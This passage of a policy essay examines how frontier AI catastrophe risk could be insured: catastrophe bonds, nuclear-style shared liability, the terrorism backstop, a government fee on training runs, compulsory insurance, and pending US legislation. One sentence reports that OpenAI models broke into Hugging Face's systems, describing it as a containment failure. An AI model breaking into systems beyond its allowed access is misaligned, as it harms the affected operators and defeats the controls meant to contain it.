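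If a reinsurer underestimates its AI losses, its shareholders pay first. Its other customers may later face higher prices, since an AI disaster could raise the cost of insuring a house in Florida, just as a typhoon in Japan can.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil proposed in AI Frontiers that developers raise money directly from investors through catastrophe bonds. A developer would set up a separate company, called a special purpose vehicle, to sell the bond and keep the investors' money in safe assets. The developer would pay the investors a yearly coupon, which works like a premium. If a defined AI disaster happened, the vehicle would release some or all of the money to pay for the damage. Victims would not have to rely on an insurer still being able to pay, because the money would be there from the start.

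The hard part of designing such a bond is defining the event that triggers payment. If the bond paid out only after a court awarded damages, the trigger would be accurate, but victims might wait years. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of resources above some threshold, would release the money quickly, but it might happen without harming anyone, or a disaster might happen without it. A bond could also pay when AI losses across the whole industry passed a set total. Nobody would have to prove which developer was at fault, but careful developers would share the cost of a careless developer's failures. Reti and Weil suggest combining triggers, for example by moving the money into escrow after a technical failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

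Existing catastrophe bonds are only a partial guide to bonds that would cover AI losses. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market records that were broken in H1 2026* (2026) reports that 81% of the money raised in the first half of 2026 was for bonds that pay according to the issuer's own losses. An insurer can estimate most of its hurricane losses within months, but an AI developer's losses would mostly be court awards, so investors' money could be tied up through years of appeals.

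The likely buyers of AI catastrophe bonds are hedge funds and specialist funds. These investors have been putting more money into insurance, and alternative capital grew 18% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Surge in Hedge Fund Money Transforms an Old Insurance Market* (2026). They like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes don't depend on the stock market, but an AI disaster could also bring down share prices. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of technology shares and $10 million of an AI bond. If a disaster wiped out the bond and cut the shares by 30%, the fund would lose $40 million at once. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but such a bet loses money whenever the shares rise. Investors would therefore probably want a higher coupon on an AI bond than on a hurricane bond with the same probability of loss.

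To reward safety, Reti and Weil would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon, based on an independent index of its precautions. If a careful developer paid 10% and a careless one 14%, the careless one would pay $4 million more a year for $100 million of cover. That is little for companies that, by their account, already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance. The idea has a precedent in a $600 million bond that North Carolina's insurer of last resort for the coast sold in 2025. It was the first bond to reward work to reduce storm damage, after several failed attempts, according to GARP (2025). Engineers know roughly how much a stronger roof reduces storm damage, but nobody has comparable measurements for AI precautions.

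The market would start small. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, and cover cost 10% to 14% of the amount insured, they would have $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. That is at most a third of Anthropic's copyright settlement. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years. Investors have enough money for that if they are willing to take the risk, since $5 billion is about 7% of today's catastrophe bonds.

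The bonds could give a better warning than an insurance policy, because investors can trade them and the price can drop the day after a worrying incident, while a policy is repriced once a year. If the safety index understated a developer's risk, its bond would sell for less than its face value. Reti and Weil add that a lack of buyers at a plausible price would suggest a higher risk than developers assume. It could also mean that investors didn't trust the trigger. If investors underestimated the risk, they would lose only what they had put in. The developer would owe the remaining damages, and the victims would bear whatever it could not pay.

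### The nuclear industry's shared bill

Nuclear power companies insure one another against part of the cost of an accident. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, a large reactor site must carry $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus 5% for legal costs. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions total roughly $16 billion. The companies owe nothing beyond that, although the law commits Congress to consider what further help victims need.

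The operator is also the only party that pays, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident. Trout thinks this rule keeps insurance affordable because insurers don't have to set aside money for the same accident under several companies' policies. In 2024 Trout proposed the same arrangement for AI, and suggested that a liability cap much above $200 billion would make developers do less without making them more careful. But reinsurers would have only $168 billion at risk if they put as much at risk on AI as on all natural disasters combined, so private insurance could cover only part of what a developer owed under such a cap.

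Only the first $500 million of cover has a price people can use to judge the risk. A single pool of insurers, American Nuclear Insurers, sells this cover at premiums based on its site inspections. The pool has no competitor, so outsiders have no second estimate to compare with its own. The second layer has no price before an accident, so it gives no early warning of the risk.

Sharing the bill for a nuclear accident does give each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. The operators' mutual insurer requires its members to belong to the institute. In one case the institute told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that managers had ignored. The utility's chief executive and chief operating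 officer lost their jobs, a more direct effect than an insurance premium would probably have had.

Weil suggests that frontier developers could share liability in the same way. There are far fewer developers than reactors, so each would owe more. To raise $15 billion, five developers would have to pay $3 billion each, about nineteen times the charge per reactor. Suppose each has a 1% chance a year of causing $15 billion of harm, and one of them halves its chance. The expected harm drops by $75 million a year, but that developer's own expected bill drops by only $15 million, because the other four would have paid the rest. It would need another reward for being careful, such as a lower premium on its private cover. The five also compete for the same customers, so they might be less willing than power companies to open their systems to a joint inspector.

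The surviving developers would also have to pay after an AI catastrophe, when they might be short of both customers and investors. Nuclear operators pay no more than about $25 million per reactor a year, so the full charge takes more than six years to collect, and they can count on selling electricity throughout. If the shared fund proved too small or the developers could not pay, the victims would bear the loss unless Congress voted to compensate them.

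### The terrorism backstop

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers began to exclude terrorism from their policies. Congress responded in 2002 with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which created a public backstop, a government promise to pay losses above what private insurers cover. The act requires insurers to offer businesses terrorism cover. If an attack causes more than $200 million of insured losses across the industry, each insurer pays claims up to 20% of the premiums it collected the year before in the lines of business the act covers. The government pays 80% of the rest.

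If an insurer collected $1 billion in such premiums and an attack costs it $700 million, it pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $500 million, or $300 million in all. The government pays the other $400 million. Once insured losses across the industry reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor the insurers that have paid their share owe any more. Weil notes that Congress chose this cap and could choose another for AI. The current cap is 0.6% of the COVID-19 estimate.

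The government charges insurers no premium for its promise. The Treasury can recover some of its spending later through a surcharge on commercial policies, which businesses far from the attack would also pay. If the attack in the example has a 1% chance each year, the promise cuts the insurer's expected annual loss from $7 million to $3 million, and the loss it needs capital for from $700 million to $300 million. The insurer can then charge much less, even though the attack is just as likely. The price still reflects a building's location and how well its owner protects it, but only for the part of the loss that the insurer keeps.

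If insurers underestimate the risk of terrorism, they pay part of the loss, taxpayers pay a larger part, and other businesses repay some of the taxpayers' part. Victims bear any losses above $100 billion themselves. Congress's 2019 extension of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act runs to the end of 2027. Unless Congress renews it, a one-year policy sold in mid-2027 would lose the government's support halfway through, so insurers' prices can also change with the political prospects for renewal.

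As it stands, TRIA would do little to cover AI losses because it applies only to attacks that the Treasury secretary certifies as terrorism. It could cover a terrorist attack carried out with AI, but not a developer's accident.

### Trout's fee for losses that nobody can insure

A government can pay more than any insurer because it can tax and borrow. The US federal government collects about $5 trillion a year, so the COVID-19 estimate equals roughly three years of federal revenue. Trout argues that governments in effect already insure the largest disasters, whether they want to or not, because nobody would believe a promise not to help the victims. AI developers benefit from this implicit guarantee without paying for it.

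Trout proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program, in which each developer would pay a fee before every training run above a certain size. A run's size would depend on the amount of computing and how efficiently the training method uses it. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for disasters too large to insure. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do, and the yearly survey of experts and developers would supply the probabilities. Developers that had skipped the latest survey could not start a new run.

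Suppose the survey's estimate is a 0.1% chance that a training run leads to a $2 trillion disaster. The fee would be $2 billion, or $200 million if the chance were 0.01%. The fee is proportional to the probability because the government doesn't have to pay investors to keep $2 trillion ready. By contrast, the premium for a thousand firms sharing one model hardly reflected the probability. Of these arrangements, Trout's fee would give the clearest warning, if the survey was right.

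Trout designed the fee partly in response to the nuclear programme's early years, when the government promised to pay losses above the private layer. The government charged each plant according to its maximum power output, so a careless plant paid the same as a careful one of equal size. Trout's fee could have a similar weakness if it depended mainly on the amount of computing, because a developer could then lower it by training a smaller model but not by testing the model more thoroughly. To avoid this, the survey would have to ask about each developer's precautions, and the respondents would have to know enough about them to answer.

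Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research that developers need but none wants to fund alone. The government would add to developers' contributions under a formula called quadratic financing, which takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the sum. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, but developers could cheat by agreeing to fund one another's projects, so the scheme would need rules against collusion.

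Weil would rather have courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the harm done, when an AI system nearly causes a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk it had taken. Trout objects that such awards might be unconstitutional, that courts would estimate the risk inconsistently, and that developers might spend more on lawyers than on safety. Developers also couldn't know the amount in advance, so the damages would not act as a price. But a near-miss is an actual event that a court can examine, and the experts answering Trout's survey might have no comparable evidence.

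Nobody who sets Trout's fee would lose money if it were too low, because the survey's payments don't depend on whether a disaster happens. Taxpayers would have to cover the shortfall. It can be large even for a well-understood risk such as flooding. Congress cancelled $16 billion of the federal flood insurance programme's debt in 2017, but the programme still owes $22.5 billion, according to *Insurance Price Controls*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets.

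Trout accepts that a government is as judgment-proof as an insurer for existential risks, meaning disasters that could end humanity. For those risks, the fee would work only as a tax on dangerous training runs, because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim.

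## Should AI developers have to buy insurance?

Insurers and investors might provide a few billion dollars of cover for AI disasters, but a developer may decide it is better off without insurance. Some scholars therefore want the law to require developers to buy insurance.

### Why a developer might go without

Suppose a start-up with $10 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million a year. The start-up can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. An insurer would charge at least $200 million a year to cover the whole $20 billion, so the start-up would sensibly refuse.

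The start-up also has too little reason to be careful. A safety measure that costs $80 million a year and halves the chance of disaster would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but would save the start-up only $50 million. If the law required the start-up to buy full cover, and the insurer priced it accurately, the measure would cut the premium by about $100 million, which is more than the measure costs.

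Trout gave other reasons for requiring insurance in 2024. Companies that underestimate the danger tend to move fastest, so the industry's leaders are probably too optimistic to buy enough insurance. If every developer has to buy cover, insurers need not worry that only the riskiest will apply. Insurers might also make developers safer by inspecting them, setting conditions and paying for safety research, though critics dispute this claim the most.

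### Trout's proposal of 2024

Trout's plan applies only to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law could define them by the size of the damage, the type of technical failure, the use of certain weapons or an attack on something vital such as a power grid.

After such an event, the developer would be strictly liable, meaning it would owe damages even if it had been careful. As in nuclear law, nobody else would be liable and the amount would be capped. Even without a cap, bankruptcy limits what developers can pay. Trout would set the cap well above a developer's likely assets and require insurance, so victims could collect more than they could from the developer alone.

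Trout expects that insurers would have to pool their money to offer this much cover. A single pool could afford safety research and inspections that competing insurers might skip, because it would have no rivals to copy its results or take the clients it had made safer.

### Weil's proposal of 2026

In July 2026 Weil proposed compulsory insurance as an alternative to private auditing of AI developers. Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and others have argued that governments should license private organisations to check whether developers meet public safety goals. The developer would usually choose the organisation and pay it. Weil compares this to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for a lenient rating agency. The government could withdraw the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need the expertise to recognise them, and its lack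 of expertise was a main reason for using private auditors.

An insurer has reason to estimate risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if its estimate is too low and loses the client if it is too high. Weil's example is Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies the safety of billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who wanted honest tests of electrical equipment because they paid when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for the tests today, and this still works because the people who buy a toaster are the ones it might hurt. But frontier AI may hurt people who never bought anything from the developer. Cars can also hurt people who didn't buy them, and car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

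Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent. Weil gives no figure for the minimum. The insurers would hire the technical specialists and write safety rules into their policies. Each policy would last a year and cover the whole company. The insurer would reassess the risk if the developer started a major training run or released a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it.

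Weil concedes that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, because insurers couldn't pay the full losses. Weil's plan would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some public oversight of extreme risks. Outsiders might learn more from the assessments than from the premiums. When the cost of capital makes up most of a premium, a published estimate of a 1% chance of disaster is much easier to interpret than a price of 8% of the policy limit.

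Holding insurers to these estimates would be difficult. If an insurer publishes a 0.1% chance of a disaster and the disaster happens the next year, the estimate may still have been reasonable. A court could more easily punish an insurer that hid its real estimate or skipped its tests. Weil accepts that, for losses beyond its capital, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor.

Weil replies that the same precautions, such as guarding against model theft and monitoring AI agents, reduce both small and extreme losses. The incident in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems supports this argument, since the same containment failures could lead to something much worse. The argument is weaker for a danger that may cause no small losses first, such as a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

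### What cyber insurance did for security

The US government once had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand it, expecting insurers to find out which protections worked and give discounts for them. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* that the market grew but did little to make computers safer.

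Companies often kept cyberattacks secret, so insurers had poor data, and attackers changed their methods once their targets improved their defenses. Insurers also had a reason to avoid detailed incident records, because customers suing the policyholder might obtain them. Insurers judged a company's security mostly by questionnaire. A company could truthfully say that it used multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts. Most insurers ended up setting premiums by revenue and industry, so a retailer that doubled its security budget would pay about the same as a careless competitor of equal size.

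Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, which is harder to inspect and has even less loss data. They want the government to require early tests, audits and reports of AI harms. Congress did not pass a law on reporting cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the government had turned to insurers.

Cyber insurers did have some success. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries about cyber risk with making multi-factor authentication standard. Trout makes the same point in the 2025 article on regulation by insurance, arguing that an insurer that can't price a precaution can still refuse to cover companies that lack it. For AI, Trout suggests requiring defences against prompt injection, where attackers hide instructions in text that an AI agent will read. But multi-factor authentication was a simple measure that experts agreed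 on, and few such measures exist for frontier AI.

Trout also replies that a government agency would struggle as much as an insurer, because most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. This weakens Schwarcz and Wolff's case for direct regulation, but it does not show that insurers would do better.

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey and Abraham predict that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated, since cyber insurance also started small and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They may well be right about ordinary AI losses, but the growth of cyber insurance is weak evidence that compulsory insurance would improve safety. According to CSIS, the cyber market took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify its customers' security.

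### When insurance makes companies safer

Insurers have a mixed record as safety regulators in other fields too. Companies that insure employers against discrimination claims mostly coach them on avoiding lawsuits, and insurers of company directors often do little to prevent misconduct. Research cited by Trout suggests insurance sometimes made frequent, minor pollution worse but reduced the risk of catastrophic leaks. American drivers who let their insurer monitor them became about 30% safer.

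In 2025 Trout suggested that the results vary so much because insurance can improve safety only if companies would otherwise take too little care and the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that comes from having someone else pay.

Trout now rejects part of the 2024 case for compulsory insurance. Trout estimated that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial cover, and asked whether frontier developers could pay that much themselves. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Many start-ups could not, and OpenAI might have raised the money from investors or collapsed. The largest companies therefore already have a reason to avoid disasters that insurers could pay for, and neither they nor their insurers could pay for a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

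Compulsory insurance would do little even for the start-up with $10 billion. If it had to buy $2 billion of cover that pays only after its own assets are gone, halving the chance of disaster would save it $50 million in expected losses and roughly $10 million in premium, still less than the $80 million cost of the safety measure. For premiums alone to make a developer take the danger seriously, it would have to buy far more cover than insurers are likely to sell.

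Trout thinks that other pressures matter more. Developers are racing for market share, and each can copy the others' safety research, so none wants to pay for much of it. A disaster at one company would also damage the reputation of all. Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority. An insurer could help by applying the same minimum standards to every developer, because a company that met them would not fall behind its competitors. This argument requires only that the insurer know which standards to set, not that it charge an accurate premium.

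On the second point, the table lists the main conditions in Trout's account that make insurers effective, and how frontier developers compare.

| Condition | Why it helps | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few large clients | One inspection can prevent a huge claim | Met |
| Policies above about $100 million | Insurers give them much more attention | Met by few developers, if any besides OpenAI |
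| Clear, strict liability | Clients gain less from hiding evidence or disputing fault | Not met |
| Claims that follow quickly | Insurers can soon charge careless clients more | Uncertain |
| A risk that changes slowly | Last year's lessons still apply | Not met |
| A specialist insurer, ideally one owned by its clients | It knows the industry and gains from cheap prevention | Not met for catastrophes |
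| Little competition between insurers | Rivals can't copy an insurer's safety research | No real market for catastrophe cover yet |

Clear liability is especially important because an insurer can reduce its claims by helping the client do less harm or by helping the client win in court. If victims have to prove negligence, helping the client win may be cheaper. Some cyber insurers hire lawyers who keep damaging findings out of plaintiffs' reach. Courts also tend to judge negligence by what other companies do, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might profit from keeping standards low. Strict liability removes much of this incentive, and in this respect Trout's 2024 plan addresses a well-documented failure of liability insurance. Weil's July essay does not say which liability rule should apply.

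### How to design a requirement

Trout compares two forms of compulsory insurance. In the first, many developers and users of AI would have to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would probably offer it, but they would learn mostly from small claims and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. Trout expects this version to do little for safety. Trout deserves credit for saying so, since a broad requirement would probably bring more customers to AIUC, Trout's employer.

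The second form would apply only to the few companies at the frontier and only to named catastrophic risks. Each company would need at least $2 billion of cover. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Developers could not use a captive insurer, because they would control it.

Private insurers would probably not offer this much cover, and Trout expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million. Trout would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer they own together, as nuclear operators have done. If developers refused, the government would make insurance companies cover them jointly. Five developers would need to put in $400 million each for the mutual to pay one $2 billion claim in full. The mutual could borrow engineers from its members, who understand the technology better than any insurer.

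A mutual might be good for safety, but its price would be a less reliable warning because the companies whose risk it priced would own it. Like nuclear operators, each would want the others to be careful, but all five would gain if the public thought the industry was safe. A joint pool of insurance companies would be risking outsiders' money, so its price would be a more independent estimate, though Trout thinks the pool would do less than a mutual to reduce losses. Either would produce only one price, as happens with nuclear liability cover. Competing insurers, which Weil relies on, would give several prices but might underprice the risk to win clients.

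Another danger is that insurers may hold too little capital. A developer that buys insurance only because it has to may choose the cheapest policy, whether or not the insurer could pay a claim. Trout would accept only insurers with a high financial rating, such as A or better from A.M. Best. Weil relies on ordinary solvency rules and argues that the government would not need expertise in AI to apply them. But how much capital is enough depends on the probability of disaster. If insurers had to hold enough to survive all but the worst year in 200, one that put the yearly chance of a $2 billion claim at 0.4% could hold almost nothing extra for it, while one that put the chance at 0.6% would need the whole $2 billion. To check an insurer's estimate, the regulator would have to form its own view of AI risk. Otherwise it would have to require full backing for every policy, and most of the premium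 would then go toward the cost of capital.

Compulsory cover could also shut out smaller companies. At an annual premium of 10% of the limit, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, almost seven times the annual revenue Trout reported for the French developer Mistral in 2025. Trout also argues that if captive insurers counted towards the requirement, the largest developers would insure themselves and leave smaller competitors in a market with few sellers. A law could require less cover from smaller developers. Weil argues that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars can afford premiums in line with its risks, and that a company that can't should slow down. That argument holds only to the extent that the premium reflects the danger rather than the insurer's cost of capital.

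The ALI Adviser's *Insurability and Liability for AI Caused Harms* objects more broadly that strict liability would make it much more expensive to compensate injured people through insurance. This is a serious problem for a rule that covers every AI mistake, but less so for Trout's plan, which is limited to rare catastrophes.

### The law in December 2026

No American law appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models cause, and no pending bill seems to propose it. California's S.B. 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the law does not focus on liability, unlike the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier. A 2026 Connecticut law lets the state approve up to five private verification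 organisations, whose certificates can help a company in court without giving it full immunity. The European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026, is the main bill in Congress on frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill lists no duty to buy insurance. Under the bill as summarised, developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety plan and hire an independent auditor every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a licensed verification organisation to assess their precautions continuously. An organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary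 of Commerce, who could suspend the model. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, or $10 million for defying an emergency order.

Weil thinks Congress could add insurance to the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with a simple amendment, but the bill's wording would get in the way. A developer may not hire a compliance auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and an insurer that would have to pay for the developer's disasters presumably has such an interest. Verification organisations must also show that they are independent of the AI industry. The bill treats a financial stake as a conflict of interest, whereas Weil considers it the best reason to trust the assessment. The bill does give verifiers something to lose, because it threatens to take away their licence if the models they approved prove unsafe, unless they had reported the problem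 and recommended a fix. However, they would not bear the cost of the harm.

Linking insurance to verification would also exempt the companies least able to pay for losses. A developer with $3 billion in revenue and $8 billion in AI spending would need an annual audit but not a verification organisation, so it would not have to buy insurance. Only the largest companies would have to insure, and they could already pay for most losses that insurers would cover.

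The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from adding their own rules on audits, verification and incident reports for catastrophic AI risk. A state could probably still require developers to carry a minimum amount of insurance, but a state law that used insurers as verifiers might be invalid. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee that summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

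Other proposals concern who is liable. Senate negotiators want to give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care usually means liability for negligence. According to Trout, this gives insurers more reason to fight claims than strict liability does. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic AI risks on the same day.

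In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would not need a licence under the bill, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It is unclear whether the bill deals with insurance.

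*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Legal experts told Eastland that this law may be too weak, and few precedents show whether the developer or the user is liable for what an AI agent does. An insurer that covered a developer today would have to guess how courts will decide these questions as well as how safe the developer's models are.

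## Could politics hold down the price of AI insurance?

If the law made AI developers buy insurance, legislators would share the blame for its cost. They could hold the price down by limiting rates, offering cheap public cover, or reducing what victims can claim. So far the clearest pressure has been to limit what victims can claim, which lowers premiums without any decision by an insurance regulator. Any lesson about these measures drawn from home and car insurance is an inference.

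### How far state rate law reaches

Large companies mostly escape rate review. An NAIC model law would exempt commercial insurance from rate review. Grace reports that no state has adopted it but that most now have some exemption of their own. Georgia's covers certain customers, such as large companies that operate in several states. New York's dates from 2011 and covers companies with at least 50 employees, a trained risk manager, a large enough premium, and enough assets or revenue. Insurers file these customers' rates only for information. A frontier developer should qualify easily.

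In 2023, states with some exemption received 94% of commercial rate filings, but 28% of the filings in those states fell under prior approval. The 94% figure therefore overstates how free commercial insurance is. Many states still review workers' compensation rates and small-business policies.

Even where states review commercial rates, there is little sign that they suppress them. In states without an exemption, insurers' rate changes in 2023 averaged 5.6 percentage points less than their actuaries had calculated. In states with one, the gap was 4.7 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Insurers often choose to go below the actuaries' figure to win customers. After New York introduced its exemption, approval times fell by about 27 days relative to Texas, but rates did not rise, as they should have if the state had been holding them down.

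California requires prior approval of commercial insurance rates too, so it could limit what an admitted insurer charges a developer. But the developer could then buy from a surplus lines insurer or set up a captive.

Small firms that use AI are more exposed to rate control than large ones. Many buy a package that combines property and liability cover, and these packages are more likely than large companies' policies to need a regulator's prior approval. Suppose an insurer wants to add $300 to a design firm's $10,000 premium because its staff now use AI. If the regulator refuses, the insurer can attach an AI exclusion instead, and regulators have rarely rejected those. The firm would then have a gap in its cover, and its AI risk would have no price rather than a low one.

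A regulator can also lower prices by asking for discounts. CSIS suggests that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to charge less for AI systems that hold a recognised safety certificate, or to restore cover for them. If certified systems cause fewer claims, insurers have reason to offer a discount anyway. But if the commissioner pressed for a 20% discount and the certificate cut claims by only 5%, the price could fall below cost. Florida's insurers had this problem in 2007, when the state ordered a standard rate reduction whether or not their costs had fallen. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes such certificates, sponsored the CSIS research.

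Grace thinks freedom to set prices helps commercial insurers cope with disasters. She cites a 2013 study by Born and Klimaszewski-Blettner, in which commercial property insurers kept offering cover after unexpected catastrophes while home insurers in the same states withdrew. But the commercial insurers also bought more reinsurance and had spread their business over more places. Spreading business across the country would help much less against a flaw in an AI model that clients use everywhere.

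### When the law makes people buy

New Jersey, Massachusetts and South Carolina required drivers to carry insurance and then held down the price for the riskiest drivers. Each state needed a pool to cover drivers whom insurers refused, and each pool grew large.

New Jersey created its car insurance pool, the Joint Underwriting Association, in 1983 and capped the pool's rates. By 1990 the pool was $3 billion in deficit. The state replaced it with another, which lost $1 billion in two years. Private insurers, taxpayers and other drivers had to cover the losses. Insurers also had to accept high-risk drivers without charging them the full price, and by 2003, 25 companies had left the state. New Jersey drivers still paid the highest average premiums in the country in almost every year, partly because they were paying for the pool.

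In 2003 the state stopped requiring insurers to accept everybody, gave them more freedom to change rates by up to 7%, and made it easier to leave. Mercury became the first new insurer in seven years, and State Farm suspended its withdrawal. Two years after the reform, 64% of policyholders had received a reduction. By 2009 the companies that had entered since the reform held almost 29% of the market. The same law changed how the state dealt with the pool's old deficit, so freer pricing can't be credited with all of the improvement.

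In Massachusetts the pool held 73% of the car insurance market in 1989. In Illinois, where insurers set their own prices, the equivalent share never rose above 0.25%. But by 2006 the Massachusetts pool had shrunk to 5%, partly because the state had pushed high-risk drivers onto private insurers, though it was still setting every price. Because a state can shrink a pool without letting prices rise to cost, a small pool is weak evidence that prices are high enough.

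South Carolina's pool ran deficits from the start, and insurers recovered the money through a fee on other drivers. From 1988 the fee appeared as a separate line on each bill. Low-risk drivers, who had more votes, could now see what they were paying for the others. Grace credits this for the reform the legislature passed in 1997. After it took effect in 1999, the number of insurers more than doubled and the pool emptied. But the reform passed nine years after the first itemised bills, and low-risk drivers in Massachusetts never won a similar victory over the coalition of city and high-risk drivers.

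If AI developers won't form a mutual, Trout proposes a joint company as a fallback, which would closely resemble New Jersey's arrangement. Trout expects its premiums to be higher than a mutual's. A pool can operate without price controls, and the nuclear insurers' pool sets its own premiums. But legislators got involved in car insurance because the law forced people to pay high prices for it.

Suppose five developers must each buy $2 billion of cover from such a pool at $200 million a year. Legislators worry that this will shut out newcomers, so they cap the premiums of the two smallest at $20 million each. The pool is now $360 million short, and it charges the three largest an extra $120 million each. The newcomers pay a tenth of the full price however careless they are, and the three large companies pay $320 million each, so neither group's premiums reflect its risk. The large companies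 would notice the extra charge much sooner than South Carolina's drivers did, because they have accountants to check the bill. The three of them could also organise against it more easily than a million drivers could.

### Home insurance rules applied to an AI premium

The hypothetical insurer, which insures 1,000 firms that use the same AI model, needs $833 million a year to cover a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. Only $100 million of that is expected loss.

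California's old wildfire rules would have allowed the insurer to charge the average loss of the past 20 years. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is 0.99 to the power 20, or about 82%, and an insurer with that record could not charge anything for disasters. The chance of exactly one disaster in 20 years is about 17%, and the insurer could then charge $500 million a year, five times the expected loss. Over many centuries the premiums would average the correct $100 million a year, but the insurer would not charge that amount in any single year.

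The old rules also kept insurers from including the net cost of reinsurance in their rates. If the insurer paid reinsurers $833 million a year to take the whole risk and got back $100 million in an average year, it could not pass the other $733 million on to policyholders. Even if its loss record included a disaster, it would be $333 million short each year.

Since 2025 California has let home insurers use catastrophe models and charge for reinsurance. Under those rules, the regulator and the insurer could disagree about the probability of an AI disaster without changing the price much, because most of the price pays for capital. A regulator who accepted the insurer's estimate of the risk but allowed investors a 4% return instead of the 8% they want would approve $481 million, which is 42% too little.

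Shearer proposes that Congress and the states make property and casualty insurers pay out a minimum share of premiums, as federal law already does for health insurers. Shearer treats 80% as a plausible loss ratio for the industry. An 80% floor applied to the expected loss would cap the premium in the example at $125 million, or 15% of the full price. If the insurer kept the full $10 billion ready at that premium, its investors would earn 0.25% a year for their risk instead of 8%. Selling less cover would not help, because the allowed premium would shrink as well. With half the cover, the insurer could charge $62.5 million but would need $417 million.

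An insurer that held only $1.5 billion to cover claims could still pay its investors 8% out of the $125 million. After a disaster, it would pay clients 15 cents on the dollar. Solvency rules should forbid this, but a regulator who put the chance of disaster below one in 200 might see nothing wrong with it. A tight enough price limit would therefore leave the market to the insurers least able to pay claims.

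The floor would be even harsher if legislators applied it to actual claims, as federal law does for health insurers, because this insurer pays no disaster claims in 99 years out of 100. It would be much milder if they applied it to an insurer's whole business, because a company that mostly insures cars and homes could meet it despite a few expensive AI policies.

The capped price of $125 million would track the danger more closely than the unrestricted price of $833 million. If the chance of disaster doubled to 2%, the capped price would double to $250 million, while the unrestricted price would rise only to $926 million. But no sound insurer would sell at the capped price, and because it would be 1.25 times whatever expected loss the regulator accepted, people could learn just as much from the regulator's estimate.

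### Cheap public cover

A government can also lower the price by taking on part of the risk. Suppose it promises, free of charge, to pay everything above the first $1 billion of the $10 billion loss. The insurer then has an expected loss of $10 million and needs $1 billion ready. So the premium drops from $833 million to $83 million, although the model is as dangerous as before.

Suppose instead that the government charges only its average loss of $90 million a year and nothing for capital, as Florida's Cat Fund did for its extra cover in 2007. The firms would pay $173 million in all. A private company would have to charge $750 million to cover the same upper $9 billion, so none could compete.

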